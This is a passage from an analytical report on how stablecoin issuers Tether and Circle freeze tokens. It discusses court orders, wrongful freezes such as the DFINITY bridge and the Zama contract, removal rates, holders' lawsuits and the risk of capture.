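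Tether has completed smaller recoveries. Shortly after its July 2025 freeze of 796 addresses, it said it had frozen and reissued about $1.6 million linked to a Gaza-based network that US authorities accused of financing terrorism. Tether recovered that money for a government rather than for the victims of a theft.

### Waiting for a court or acting without one

The main argument for freezing funds at once is that an issuer can't do anything about USDC that a thief has already turned into ether. It can lift a mistaken freeze, although the holder may have missed a payroll by then. Weeks and Kharif note that a judge's decision could come too late to matter. In the Drift theft, an order issued the next morning would have been too late.

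The Defiant compares Drift with the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, when hackers sent 35 fraudulent payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them without waiting for a court, and $101 million of the $951 million requested got through. I think the comparison helps Circle's critics less than it seems. A bank that refuses a payment leaves the money with the customer who owns it, while an issuer that freezes an address locks up money held by someone it may not be able to identify.

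Austin Campbell, an economist quoted in The Defiant, argues that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, already obliges issuers to freeze suspected criminal funds and protects them if they do so in good faith. Circle's lawyers evidently don't read the law that way, since Circle has asked Congress for a safe harbour that it would have little need for if Campbell's reading were settled. The Drift lawsuit may test part of this.

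On the other side, Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, objects that discretionary freezes make the law "what a single executive inside a single corporation decides". Gizmodo also quotes the crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro, who says he would have given Circle the same advice as its own lawyers. Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest worries that if an issuer freezes a famous hacker's money, it has to explain why it leaves a less famous suspect alone. He concedes that the Drift money would probably help pay for North Korea's weapons.

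Drift is about as easy a case as an issuer will get, because the platform itself announced the theft and anyone could trace the tokens to the attackers' addresses. Freezing early would also have been more accurate, because stolen tokens soon pass to traders who had nothing to do with the theft. But someone at the issuer still has to decide which cases are that clear, and most freezes involve neither a public announcement nor many investigators watching. The success of the Binance freezes is good evidence for acting fast in large, obvious thefts, but much weaker evidence for letting an issuer freeze thousands of small addresses on suspicion. Even in the Binance case, Daodu reported that some of the wallets didn't belong to the hackers.

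### Assets that nobody can freeze

Whatever its policy, an issuer can freeze only its own token. After the Binance theft, the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. Ripple froze $40.5 million of the dollar token it issues but could not freeze $296 million in stolen XRP, the cryptocurrency associated with the company.

The attackers also accepted bad prices to escape a freeze. They sold about 325 million USDT for ether at a price more than 10% worse than the market's, according to Novaknown, and their total loss on bad prices was $119 million, according to one analysis. So the threat of a freeze costs thieves money even when they get out in time. If Tether traced and froze those 325 million USDT, the loss would fall on the traders who had bought them.

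Stablecoin issuers can do almost nothing about a theft of ether. Hackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly all of it in ether, and some weeks later companies had frozen only about $43 million, or 3%. Novaknown attributes the difference from the Binance case to what the hackers stole, not to how well anyone responded. I think this explains most of the gap, since the Binance wallets were full of stablecoins.

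Thieves can also choose which tokens to hold based on the risk of a freeze. Security researchers cited by The Defiant say the Bybit hackers deliberately avoided USDT. The Drift attackers went through USDC, perhaps because they expected Circle not to act. If so, Circle's restraint attracted stolen money, and freezing funds faster would have pushed some of it into other assets. That wouldn't necessarily have saved all $232 million, because attackers who expected a freeze might have bought ether sooner, at a worse price.

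Once thieves convert the money to ether, investigators have to wait for them to try to cash it in. After the Binance theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that further recovery depends on finding the funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026). An exchange can stop a customer's withdrawal of any asset it holds, including ether, so the exchange then decides whether to freeze the funds, not the issuer.

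## Do court orders prevent wrongful freezes?

Circle argues that a judge, not a company, should decide whose money to freeze, so it waits for a court order. Waiting protects holders only if the judge has good evidence and hears any reasons to doubt it. In US civil cases, the judge often hears only one side before ordering a freeze. In the best-documented cases, courts protected holders mainly at a later hearing, when someone could argue against the freeze but the tokens were already frozen.

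### What a plaintiff has to show

The usual tool is a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can grant *ex parte*, meaning before hearing from the people it affects. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff seeking an order without notice must show that irreparable harm would come before the other side could respond. Such an order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to an extension.

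The secrecy is reasonable because a holder who learns of the request can empty an address in under a minute. If the court waited to hear both sides, there might be nothing left to freeze.

In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), however, the Supreme Court held that a federal court can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment if the plaintiff seeks only damages and has no claim to those particular assets. Arnold & Porter's *Second Circuit Limits Pre-Judgment Asset Freezes in Contract Cases* (2026) describes how the appeals court that covers New York applied this rule on March 23, 2026. The court let lenders who were owed about $600 million freeze the assets of borrowers who had pledged collateral, but not those of guarantors who had pledged nothing.

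This rule makes tracing very important. A victim who lost a million dollars to fraud and wants damages is an ordinary creditor. If an expert can trace that million to the address where it is now, the victim can claim those specific tokens and ask a judge to freeze them. In *Cohn v. Popescu*, for example, the plaintiff alleges that thieves moved his assets through intermediary addresses, and he traces them to six addresses holding USDC. At a one-sided hearing, nobody is there to question such tracing.

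### The 16 business addresses

On the evening of March 23, 2026, the day of the appeals court's ruling, Circle blacklisted 16 Ethereum addresses in one batch to comply with an order in a sealed New York civil case. Because of the seal, the public doesn't know who the plaintiff is or which judge signed the order. ZachXBT, the investigator who later criticised Circle over the Drift theft, learned of the case from one of the affected businesses. In *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*, Basu (2026) gives the case number, 26-cv-2327, and reports that the plaintiff's lawyer came from the firm Willkie Farr. The plaintiff's evidence included a blockchain analysis by an expert witness whose name is also secret.

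The addresses belonged to online casinos, currency brokers, payment processors and other services. According to AMLBot, none was under sanctions or had been identified as a hacker's, and at least one belonged to a licensed exchange. Circle gave the businesses no warning. Blockchain.News' *Circle Unfreezes Hot Wallets Amid KYT Compliance Issues* (2026) reports that a major exchange's compliance checks also stopped some of the businesses' customers from withdrawing money to the frozen addresses.

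One address was the bridge contract mentioned earlier, which the DFINITY Foundation runs to connect Ethereum with another blockchain, the Internet Computer. A user deposits USDC in the contract and receives the same amount of a substitute token, ckUSDC, on the Internet Computer. To withdraw, the user gives up the ckUSDC and the contract sends USDC back. The freeze stopped the contract from sending USDC. In a thread on DFINITY's forum, *ckBridge Ethereum Address Blacklisted by Circle*, a user reported that people who had tried to withdraw had received neither their USDC nor their ckUSDC. A DFINITY developer confirmed that Circle had blacklisted the contract. Thousands of people used it, and AMLBot says none of them was connected to the lawsuit.

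Circle released the first address on March 25, a day after ZachXBT complained publicly. It belonged to the casino Goated.com and held about 131,000 USDC, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026). Circle had released two more casinos' addresses by early on March 27, and the total reached five on March 28. The total was still five in MEXC's *ZachXBT Says Circle Froze 16 Legitimate Wallets, Missed Real Hacks*, published after the Drift theft.

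It's unclear what happened to the other 11. Someone on DFINITY's forum later wrote as if Circle had quickly unfrozen the bridge, but DFINITY didn't confirm this in the thread. News reports still described the case as sealed in late May. While it remains sealed, the public can't learn from the court file why Circle released some addresses or whether the others are still frozen.

The freeze of the bridge was wrongful for its users, who were bystanders. It's harder to say whether the freeze was wrongful for the businesses, because a casino can receive stolen money without knowing it, and the plaintiff may have had a real claim to some of the tokens. The releases suggest that someone accepted that those addresses didn't belong on the list, but a private settlement could also explain them.

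ZachXBT called it perhaps the "most incompetent freeze" in a career of more than five years and blamed Circle for leaving its freezing decisions to "literally any random federal judge". Circle could not simply have ignored the order. But DFINITY publishes the bridge's address in its support pages, so Circle would probably have caught the mistake with a basic check.

### The Zama contract

In the next case, the plaintiffs asked for a freeze even though they knew the address belonged to a pool. On May 28, 2026, three investment funds that held the token of the crypto project Overnight Finance sued the project's creator, Maxim Ermilov, in a federal court in California. Token holders had voted to liquidate the project's treasury and pay themselves, and the funds accused Ermilov of moving more than $15 million out just before the vote reached a majority. Ermilov told The Block that the token gave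 holders no right to the money and that most of it belonged to him or the team (*Court-ordered Circle freeze traps $12.6 million in Zama cUSDC contract*, 2026).

The public ledger showed that about $12.5 million in disputed USDC had entered a contract run by Zama, a cryptography company. The contract pools its users' USDC and gives them tokens with encrypted balances. The plaintiffs told the court that the disputed money made up nearly all of the pool, and they offered to advance funds to compensate the other users.

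On May 29, Judge P. Casey Pitts ordered Circle to block the USDC after hearing only from the plaintiffs. He issued a text-only order, a docket entry with no separate opinion, and set a hearing for Monday, June 1. Circle blacklisted the contract that evening, locking 12,606,386 USDC. Zama was not a party to the lawsuit and had no warning.

Zama (2026) says the disputed depositor accounted for more than 99% of the pool, so everyone else's share came to less than about $126,000. Circle could freeze only the whole pool, much as Anthropic could comply with the US government's June order only by withdrawing two models from everyone. Zama's chief executive, Rand Hindi, said the company would pause its contracts for USDT and a form of ether while it investigated, although Circle's freeze applied only to USDC.

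The court lifted the freeze on Zama's contract at the Monday hearing. Zama says the court found the freeze unwarranted, but the company also credits "collaboration between the parties", so the plaintiffs may have agreed to the release. The lawsuit against Ermilov continues, according to The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract*.

The Defiant takes the case as evidence that innocent depositors can get their money out in about 72 hours, without a long legal fight. That seems optimistic as a general rule. Pitts had scheduled the hearing for the next working day, and Zama could afford lawyers in two countries. A pool with no company behind it might have nobody to send to court, and a depositor with a few hundred dollars in it would be unlikely to hire a lawyer. One trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other judges.

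### The LIBRA tokens

The LIBRA case shows more clearly what a judge can miss at a one-sided hearing, because the judge explained both decisions. Omar Hurlock, who had bought a token called LIBRA, sued the people behind it for fraud, on behalf of himself and other buyers. In May 2025 his lawyers asked a federal court in New York to freeze the proceeds without telling the defendants. They submitted declarations from a lawyer and a tracing expert, and identified two wallets holding 57,654,371 USDC.

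Judge Rochon (2025) granted the order in *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures* on May 27. Rochon reasoned that a warning might lead the defendants to move the money before Circle could freeze it, and that a temporary freeze would do them little harm. The order delayed publication of the court filings to give Circle time to act. It also allowed Circle to attend the next hearing but didn't require it to.

The freeze lasted 12 weeks, partly because the defendants asked for or agreed to more time. Judge Rochon lifted it after hearing both sides on August 19. The judge found that the buyers' losses were easy to measure in dollars, so damages after trial could make up for them, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the defendants were likely to hide the money in the meantime (hearing transcript, *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

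In May, one defendant, Hayden Davis, appeared to be avoiding the lawsuit and perhaps moving abroad. By August, he had hired lawyers and obeyed every order. Rochon said the court did not have this information when it granted the freeze.

The judge already knew in May that nobody had moved the tokens since February. But Hurlock's lawyers argued then that news of the lawsuit could prompt a transfer, and nobody was present to answer them. Once the defendants could reply, the fact that the tokens had not moved counted in their favour.

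Judge Rochon did not decide whether LIBRA was a fraud, so her ruling doesn't clear the defendants, though she was "extremely skeptical" that the plaintiffs would have shown a strong enough case. But the defendants lost the use of $57.7 million for 12 weeks on grounds that failed the first time a court heard both sides.

### Who pays if the order was wrong?

Rule 65 generally requires a private plaintiff to post security, usually a bond, to cover the costs and damages of any party the court wrongfully restrains. The judge sets the amount. A plaintiff who stands to lose a large bond has a reason not to ask for a freeze on weak evidence.

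Rochon set the bond in the LIBRA case at $100 because, according to the order, the freeze would cause minimal hardship and the defendants would soon be able to challenge it. But at an assumed interest rate of 4% a year, $57.7 million earns about $530,000 in 12 weeks. US courts generally limit compensation for a wrongful restraining order to the amount of the bond, so the defendants could have expected to recover at most $100 even if they had proved much larger losses.

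A high bond has a drawback too, since many fraud victims couldn't afford one. Davis's lawyer told the court that Hurlock had lost just $60, and no one would post half a million dollars to recover that. But Hurlock's lawyers said they represented more than 370 clients with over $10 million in losses, and a group of that size might have been able to post a bond of more than $100.

Bystanders are worse off because the rule covers only parties to the case. Someone whose USDC was stuck in Zama's contract or DFINITY's bridge may have no claim on the bond. The Zama plaintiffs' offer to compensate other users would have filled this gap, but it was voluntary. A judge could require such an offer as a condition of any order that freezes a pool.

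### The Multichain wallets

Courts did much better with the money stolen from Multichain, a bridge that lost $210 million to hackers in July 2023. Soon after the theft, the US Justice Department obtained a seizure warrant that compelled Circle to freeze three of the hackers' addresses, which held about $63 million in USDC. The department later told Circle that it would lift the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers.

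According to a court filing quoted in The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025), Circle "would not have a basis" to keep the addresses blacklisted without a valid warrant or court order. Under its own policy, Circle might have had to let unknown thieves spend money that everyone agreed was stolen.

On October 23, 2025, Multichain's liquidators, who were collecting its assets in Singapore, asked a New York bankruptcy court to intervene. Judge David S. Jones granted the request a week later and ordered Circle to keep the three addresses frozen until further notice. A group of investors suing Circle for the same USDC had already agreed with Circle that it should stay frozen.

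The evidence was unusually good, since the theft was well known and the addresses belonged to the hackers. The tokens were already frozen, so there was also less need for haste or secrecy. And a bankruptcy court routinely settles competing claims, which helps because an issuer like Circle has no good way to choose between two groups of victims who claim the same $63 million.

The order only preserved the money, though. More than two years after the theft, the victims were still waiting to get it back.

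### How mistakes get past a judge

AMLBot thinks the DFINITY bridge probably ended up on the list because of cluster analysis, in which software groups addresses according to the payments between them. If a fraudster and 5,000 honest people all send USDC to the same bridge, the fraudster's deposit looks just like a payment to an accomplice on the ledger. Unless someone has labelled the bridge as shared, the software may add it to the fraudster's group. An analyst can catch the error by looking up the address. Nobody can confirm this explanation because of the seal, but it fits how the bridge first appeared in public lists of the frozen addresses, as an unknown business wallet.

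Three parties could have caught the mistake, and each had a reason to rely on another. The plaintiff's expert worked for the side that wanted the freeze. The judge probably had no tools for checking a blockchain address and had to trust the expert. Circle had the tools, but disobeying a court is much riskier than obeying.

Circle sometimes resists orders, but in the Wisconsin case reported by ICIJ, it said that it couldn't replace the stolen tokens, not that the police had traced them to the wrong place. An issuer can also obey an order and still tell the court about a mistake in it. Circle could have frozen all 16 addresses and told the court the same evening that one was a public bridge.

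The lack of notice then delayed the correction. Secrecy makes sense before a freeze, but much less so afterwards, when the tokens can't move. Notifying an anonymous holder isn't technically difficult. One of the funds in the Zama case, Patagon Management, had previously served court papers on a missing defendant by sending him a crypto token. The Abu Dhabi court that froze the assets stolen from Binance also allowed notice by blockchain, according to Radar Digital's *Binance obtains US$ 6.5 billion court order via blockchain* (2026). By contrast, the businesses whose tokens were frozen in March had still received no explanation from the court or Circle three days later, and the first release came after an outsider complained on social media.

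A fixed hearing date helped most, because Zama knew on the day of the freeze that it had to persuade a particular judge by Monday. When Tether freezes someone's USDT at the request of the police, the holder usually has no such date.

Judges refuse some requests. In *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), a crypto fraud case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused a one-sided restraining order but let the plaintiff gather some evidence early. The Block reports that a New Jersey court refused to make Circle block a disputed wallet in an earlier case brought by Newton AC/DC Fund, another plaintiff in the Zama case. It is unclear how often judges refuse, because refusals rarely make the news.

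Larger requests may also be harder for even a careful judge to check. Binance's lawyers identified 26,000 addresses connected to the theft. No judge can review that many one by one, so the holders' protection depends mostly on how good the tracing is and how soon they can object.

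## How often are freezes wrong, and what can the holder do?

No judge has to review Tether's discretionary freezes, so there is often no court record of whether they were right. The nearest thing to an error rate is how often Tether lifts them. According to BlockSec, Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses in 2025 and removed 150 of them (3.6%) from the blacklist before the year ended. It removed half of those within 18.2 days, but some holders waited months, and one waited 278 days, which raised the mean to 55.4 days.

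The true share of wrongful freezes could be much lower than 3.6% or much higher.

### Why removals are a poor measure of mistakes

Tether sometimes lifts a justified freeze, for example when the police ask it to hold tokens while they investigate and then drop the case. BlockSec suggests that most of the freezes that were lifted quickly were either mistakes or temporary holds of this kind, but the ledger doesn't record which.

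However, many people never contest a mistaken freeze. A third of the addresses were empty when Tether froze them, so their holders had nothing to recover and may not have noticed. Another 459 held between $100 and $10,000, and a lawyer could easily cost more than that.

The count also stops on December 31. Tether froze 197 addresses in December, and on average they had only about two weeks to come off the blacklist before the count ended, which is less than the median wait. The cutoff probably makes the published waiting times too short as well. If Tether froze an address in July 2025 and released it the following May, the average doesn't include that wait.

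Slow removals seem to be common. In 2025 Tether released 231 addresses that it had frozen in earlier years, more than the number it froze and released within 2025. It had frozen about 3,100 addresses in 2023 and 2024 combined, so as many as 7% of those may have come off the blacklist in 2025 alone. EMM Legal mistakenly applies a 3.6% removal rate for a single year's freezes to all addresses ever blacklisted.

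### One removal rate, two error rates

Suppose an issuer freezes 1,000 addresses and later lifts 36 of the freezes. These invented numbers show two ways that could happen:

| | Low-error issuer | High-error issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes lifted | 36 | 36 |
| Wrongful freezes that the issuer lifted | 9 | 30 |
| Wrongful freezes that the issuer never lifted | 3 | 170 |
| All wrongful freezes | 12 | 200 |
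| True error rate | 1.2% | 20% |

An outsider who counts removals can't distinguish the low-error issuer from the high-error one. The low-error issuer corrects most of its mistakes, and most of the freezes it removes were justified holds that had ended. The high-error issuer leaves 170 people's tokens wrongly frozen.

The true error rate is the removal rate times the share of removals that corrected a mistake, divided by the share of mistakes that the issuer corrected. That gives 1.2% for the low-error issuer (3.6% × 0.25 ÷ 0.75) and about 20% for the high-error issuer (3.6% × 0.83 ÷ 0.15).

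If Tether published a reason for each removal, readers could calculate the share that corrected a mistake. The share of mistakes that Tether corrected is harder to find, because the total includes mistakes that nobody has acknowledged. An independent reviewer would have to take a random sample of freezes, including ones that no holder contested, and examine the request and the tracing behind each. In a sample of 300, the reviewer would expect to find about four mistakes if the issuer were the low-error one and 60 if it were the high-error one, so even a small audit could distinguish them. It would also help to know how much money was at each address, since wrongly freezing an empty address usually does little harm.

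### When Tether has destroyed the tokens

Tether can lift a freeze until it burns the frozen tokens, which destroys them permanently. In 2025 it burned $698 million in frozen USDT, in 710 transactions. BlockSec compares this with the $1.26 billion Tether froze that year and concludes that Tether eventually destroyed more than half of the frozen money. But Tether often burns tokens long after freezing them, so some of the tokens burned in 2025 were probably frozen in earlier years.

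In US forfeiture cases, months can pass between a freeze and a seizure warrant. In one complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice says Tether froze an address in June 2024 and a judge issued a seizure warrant in August. Tether then burned the tokens, and in November it issued 577,578 new USDT to a government wallet. In another case, the department obtained its warrant eleven months after the freeze.

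Victims may still get their money back after a burn. Tether burned the most in June 2025, when it destroyed $239 million in 21 burns. BlockSec believes this money couldn't be returned to victims, but the $225 million forfeiture case mentioned earlier began the same month. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) traces the money in that case to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims. The similar amounts and dates suggest, but don't prove, that most of the June burns were a step in seizing that money.

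Reissuing tokens can also partly repair a mistaken burn. If the government holds the new tokens and its case fails, it can give them to the original holder. In a US civil forfeiture case, someone who claims to be an innocent owner can ask the court for the replacement tokens.

But reissuing tokens can't bring back customers the holder lost while the money was frozen, and if the authorities have already paid the new tokens to victims, there may be nothing left to return. Tether could create another batch for the holder, but it would have to back both batches with dollars and so pay for the mistake itself. EMM Legal warns that after a burn the holder can only claim compensation, which is harder to argue for than the return of existing tokens. It advises holders who expect a burn to ask a court for an urgent order to stop it.

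### Riverstone and the Bulgarian police

Three sets of plaintiffs have sued Tether in federal court in Manhattan over discretionary freezes. News outlets have reported no ruling in these cases on whether a freeze was lawful, so much of what is known about the cases is allegation.

Riverstone Consultancy, a Houston company, sued Tether on October 13, 2025. DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police* reports that Tether had frozen $44.72 million in USDT in eight of the company's wallets on April 4. Riverstone alleges that Tether did so at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria. It says that when it contacted Tether, Tether referred it to the police, who ignored its inquiries.

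Riverstone's main argument is that under Bulgaria's treaties, a request to freeze assets abroad has to go through the country's central authorities, and a local police department can't simply write to a foreign company. Even if this is right, it may not win the case. Treaties of this kind govern how states ask each other for help, and Tether could reply that it helped the police voluntarily, as its terms allow.

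Tether did not respond to DL News, but others have questioned where the money came from. ZachXBT wrote that it was "several hops" from investment scams, meaning it had passed through several addresses on the way, and described Riverstone as a Hong Kong shell company. Riverstone says it controls the wallets for an unnamed client, and its lawyer didn't answer questions about the tokens.

ZachXBT's evidence is suggestive, but an honest business can also end up on a blacklist for being a few hops away from stolen funds. Both sides could be partly right, since the police may have used the wrong channel to freeze money that really was stolen. In that case, a court that released the tokens on procedural grounds could be returning them to a thief's associates.

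Riverstone is seeking the release of the tokens, at least $44.72 million in damages, and interest. It accuses Tether of conversion and of breaching a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in someone else's interests). It also claims unjust enrichment because Tether keeps earning interest on the reserves behind the frozen tokens. Law360's *Riverstone Consultancy Inc. v. Tether Holdings Limited et al* (2025) lists Victor Marrero as the judge.

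### The Thai businessmen and the later warrant

Two Thai businessmen are suing over 42,417,785.62 USDT at ten Ethereum addresses, in a dispute that centres on the dates. According to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*, the public ledger shows that Tether froze all ten addresses within two and a half minutes on October 30, 2025. The seizure warrant cited in the complaint is dated February 19, 2026, 16 weeks later.

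The ledger shows the date of the freeze but not the reason. The plaintiffs allege that Tether acted on an informal request from US officials, including some from Homeland Security Investigations. Cobo, a crypto custody company, says the court has not accepted this account or found that Tether broke the law. The plaintiffs also challenge Tether's power to block transfers on its own authority, according to the crypto data site Coin360.

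Tether has a reasonable practical defence. If it had waited for the warrant, the holders would have had 16 weeks to move the money. A US judge did eventually issue the seizure warrant, which requires probable cause, so someone outside Tether and the police has now looked at the evidence, although probably without hearing from the holders.

The plaintiffs can answer that a warrant issued in February doesn't authorise a freeze the previous October. Even if the government is entitled to the money, they could argue that Tether had no right to hold it before the warrant was issued. Their losses from those 16 weeks might be small compared with $42.4 million, but a ruling in their favour would matter to many other holders, because freezing before a warrant appears to be routine. In a third forfeiture case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) describes a freeze in March 2024 and a warrant at the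 end of July.

### Conduit and the Brazilian investigation

Conduit, which uses stablecoins for cross-border payments, sued Tether on October 5, 2026, more than a year after Tether froze $2.76 million of the company's USDT. Conduit compares the wallet to its "operating bank account" (Baird, 2026, *Conduit sues Tether over $2.76 million freeze*).

The freeze allegedly arose from a Brazilian federal police investigation involving Onix, a former customer of Conduit. According to Conduit, the police confirmed that they never flagged its wallet, and a Brazilian court confirmed that it was not under investigation. Conduit also says Onix stopped using its platform in April 2025, about a month before the wallet was created.

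InternetUA's *Conduit подала до суду на Tether через заморожені $2,76 млн у USDT* (2026) gives Conduit's explanation of what went wrong. Conduit says the Brazilian police sent a list of suspicious addresses to the T3 Financial Crime Unit, and Tether then identified more wallets itself. Conduit believes Tether added its wallet at that stage.

If Conduit is right about the police, this looks like the most clearly wrongful of the three freezes. But an innocent company can still receive stolen money. Between its creation in May and the freeze on September 24, the wallet handled more than 4,400 transactions worth over $1.1 billion. BlockSec explains in its white paper that when a tainted payment enters a company's main pool of money, the whole pool is at risk of being frozen. Conduit denies that any transaction in the wallet was connected to Onix or its affiliates. Tether could test that denial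 by producing its tracing of the funds, but Conduit says it has never received an explanation.

### Asking the issuer

A holder normally starts with Tether, because only Tether can lift the freeze. EMM Legal advises saving everything first, including transaction histories, records identifying the counterparties, and any messages from Tether or the police. The holder then has to show where the money came from, what it was for and who owns it. Ideally, the holder also shows that Tether froze the address because it was close to suspicious activity, not because the holder took part in it. A deployer banned by its AI provider similarly has to start by appealing to the company that cut it off.

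This is probably how many of the 150 addresses came off the blacklist, although Tether doesn't say. It works best when the mistake is obvious, as when an analyst has mislabelled an exchange's wallet. Holders who don't know what they're accused of have a harder time, because a business with thousands of payments can't easily prove that all of them were clean and may spend weeks documenting one that wasn't in question.

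Tether may also decline to discuss the matter. According to the lawsuit, it directed Riverstone to the police. Conduit says it repeatedly asked for its tokens back in 2026 and made a formal demand on August 19 with a deadline of five working days, but received no reply.

### Asking the agency

If the police requested the freeze, they are the most likely to persuade Tether to lift it. EMM Legal recommends asking them for the grounds and then, on a lawyer's advice, giving them records that show the holder received the money innocently. Legal advice is important here because the police may still suspect the holder. If the police are foreign, EMM Legal suggests also approaching the authorities in the holder's own country.

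The simplest way this fails is that the police don't reply, which Riverstone says happened to it. A police department on another continent has little reason to answer a Texan company's emails, and Tether apparently didn't treat the department's silence as a reason to lift the freeze.

Conduit says it did get an answer from the police, who told it they had never flagged the wallet and so had no request to withdraw. If Tether adds addresses to a police list on its own judgment, a holder can clear their name with the police and still have their wallet frozen.

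### Going to court

A lawsuit forces Tether to respond, but it is slow and expensive. The three cases involve between $2.76 million and $44.72 million, and a claim for a few thousand dollars would rarely justify the cost. At the start of December 2026, Riverstone's case was more than a year old, and 20 months had passed since Tether froze its tokens.

Tether is also based abroad, which makes it harder to sue in the United States. According to one court filing, even the U.S. Department of Justice couldn't serve Tether with a seizure warrant, obtained in January 2024, within the 14 days allowed. Tether, which the filing places in the British Virgin Islands, was willing to carry out the warrant, but burning and reissuing the tokens took coordination.

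A ruling in a different kind of dispute is somewhat encouraging for plaintiffs. The bankrupt crypto lender Celsius sued Tether for about $4 billion over the liquidation of its bitcoin, and Tether asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the case. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of June 2025 dismissed part of it and let the rest continue. DL News' *Offshore firms beware* cites a legal expert who thinks the decision opens the way for US companies to pursue foreign crypto firms. The decision doesn't settle whether Tether may freeze someone's tokens without a court order.

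Once a plaintiff gets Tether into court, the case will probably depend on Tether's terms, which let it freeze tokens when it considers this prudent. Someone who bought USDT from a trader or received it as payment could say they never agreed to those terms. Tether could also argue that the holder's complaint is really against the government that asked for the freeze. That argument is stronger in the Thai case, where there is now a warrant, than in Conduit's, where the police allegedly never asked for a freeze.

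Other people may also claim the holder's frozen tokens. In a filing published by Docket Alarm, creditors trying to collect court judgments say that Tether's frozen wallets include about 530 million USDT with "exposure" to known North Korean addresses and 403 million with exposure to Iranian ones. They plan to ask a court to make Tether hand over tokens that belong to either country. The creditors recognise that a wallet can have exposure without its tokens belonging to either country, so an honest trader who was once paid from such an address might have to fight the creditors as well as Tether.

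### Proving loss

A holder who wins on the law may recover little money without also proving how much the freeze cost them. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against Tether on a related point. The plaintiffs, USDT buyers who were worried about Tether's reserves, hadn't shown an injury. Debevoise (2023), the law firm that represented Tether, had pointed out that USDT kept its price of $1 and that buyers who regretted their purchase could always sell.

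That defence doesn't fit a freeze, since a holder whose tokens are frozen can't sell them at any price. Losses beyond the tokens themselves are harder to prove. Riverstone says it missed investment opportunities but hasn't named them. Conduit is more specific, alleging that it handled fewer payments, lost business, laid off staff and closed offices.

Tether may ask how losing $2.76 million could so badly hurt a company that moved $1.1 billion in four months. Conduit could plausibly answer that most of the money a payment company moves belongs to its customers, and that its own working capital can be far smaller. It would still need financial records and witnesses to show that the freeze caused the layoffs.

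Conduit wants at least another $2.76 million on top of its tokens, and the profits Tether earned on the reserves behind them. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, those reserves would earn about $110,000 a year. Nearly all of the additional money would therefore have to come from proven business losses.

### Compared with court-ordered freezes

A court order gives the holder someone to argue with and a date on which to do it. When the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Circle to freeze the USDC in two wallets in the LIBRA case, it also set a hearing for June 9, 2025, about two weeks later. The judge had put her reasons on the record and, according to the transcript, had warned that she might change her mind after hearing more. Conduit says Tether has given it neither reasons nor a date to argue its case.

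The court route isn't always faster. Zama's users got their USDC back after a weekend, but the LIBRA freeze lasted 12 weeks, longer than the mean wait for the addresses that Tether released in 2025. Circle is publicly known to have released only five of the 16 business addresses it froze under a sealed order. Tether's mean leaves out everyone who was still waiting at the end of the year, so the two routes can't be compared fairly on speed.

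Holders may have a better chance of recovering damages when no court ordered the freeze. The defendants in the LIBRA case could probably have recovered no more than the $100 bond, and Circle could say it had only obeyed a judge. According to the plaintiffs, Tether had no such order in Riverstone's or Conduit's case. No bond limits what Tether might owe, and it has plenty of money to pay damages. But the holder has to win the lawsuit first, and Tether doesn't have to set any money aside before it freezes an address.

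## Who can turn the freeze power to their own ends?

Conduit accuses Tether of freezing money it should not have frozen. An issuer could also have an improper motive for freezing money that should be frozen, or leave stolen money unfrozen because that is more profitable. Both would be capture, because the power would no longer serve its stated purpose. Issuers say they freeze tokens to stop crime and obey the law, so evidence of capture has to show that something else drove the decision.

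### What counts as capture

If Tether freezes the importer's address because an analyst mistook it for a scammer's, that is an error, and nobody meant to gain from it. If Tether instead freezes it because the importer buys oil from a company under US sanctions, the freeze does what sanctions are meant to do, though many people may think the sanctions are cruel.

If an official cites money laundering to request the freeze, but does so because the official's brother runs a rival import business, that is capture. It is still capture if the importer did launder money, because the official chose the target to help the brother.

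Capture is therefore harder to detect than error. Tracing can show that stolen money passed through an address, but not why an official chose to freeze that address out of thousands with a similar history. Proving the reason usually takes internal messages or proof that the official left comparable addresses alone.

### Freezes that serve US foreign policy

In January 2026 Tether froze about $182 million in USDT on the Tron blockchain. Press reports tied the funds to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, which the United States had sanctioned in 2019 to cut off money to the Venezuelan government. If the reports are right, the freeze served American foreign policy, but so does every freeze under those sanctions. No public evidence shows that Tether or the US government had a private purpose.

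The $344 million freeze in April is harder to judge. TMGM's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* reports that Tether acted after the US government shared information that helped identify two addresses. Tether mentioned sanctions evasion, criminal networks and other illicit activity, but did not specify which applied or who owned the money. The owner could have been a drug gang or a foreign state. There may be an innocent reason for the missing details: investigators often protect open cases this way, and it is quite plausible that they were doing so here.

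Tether said at the time that it had frozen $4.4 billion in total, of which more than $2.1 billion, nearly half, was tied to US law enforcement. Tether works with agencies in dozens of countries, but US priorities shape the use of the power more than any other country's. This isn't proof of favouritism, because American agencies investigate a lot of crypto crime.

Tether also has commercial reasons to keep American officials happy. In January 2026 it launched a separate stablecoin for the US market, where it needs regulators' cooperation. An issuer in that position might grant a weak freeze request to earn goodwill. There is no public evidence that Tether has done so, and a company that only wanted to help catch criminals would behave in much the same way.

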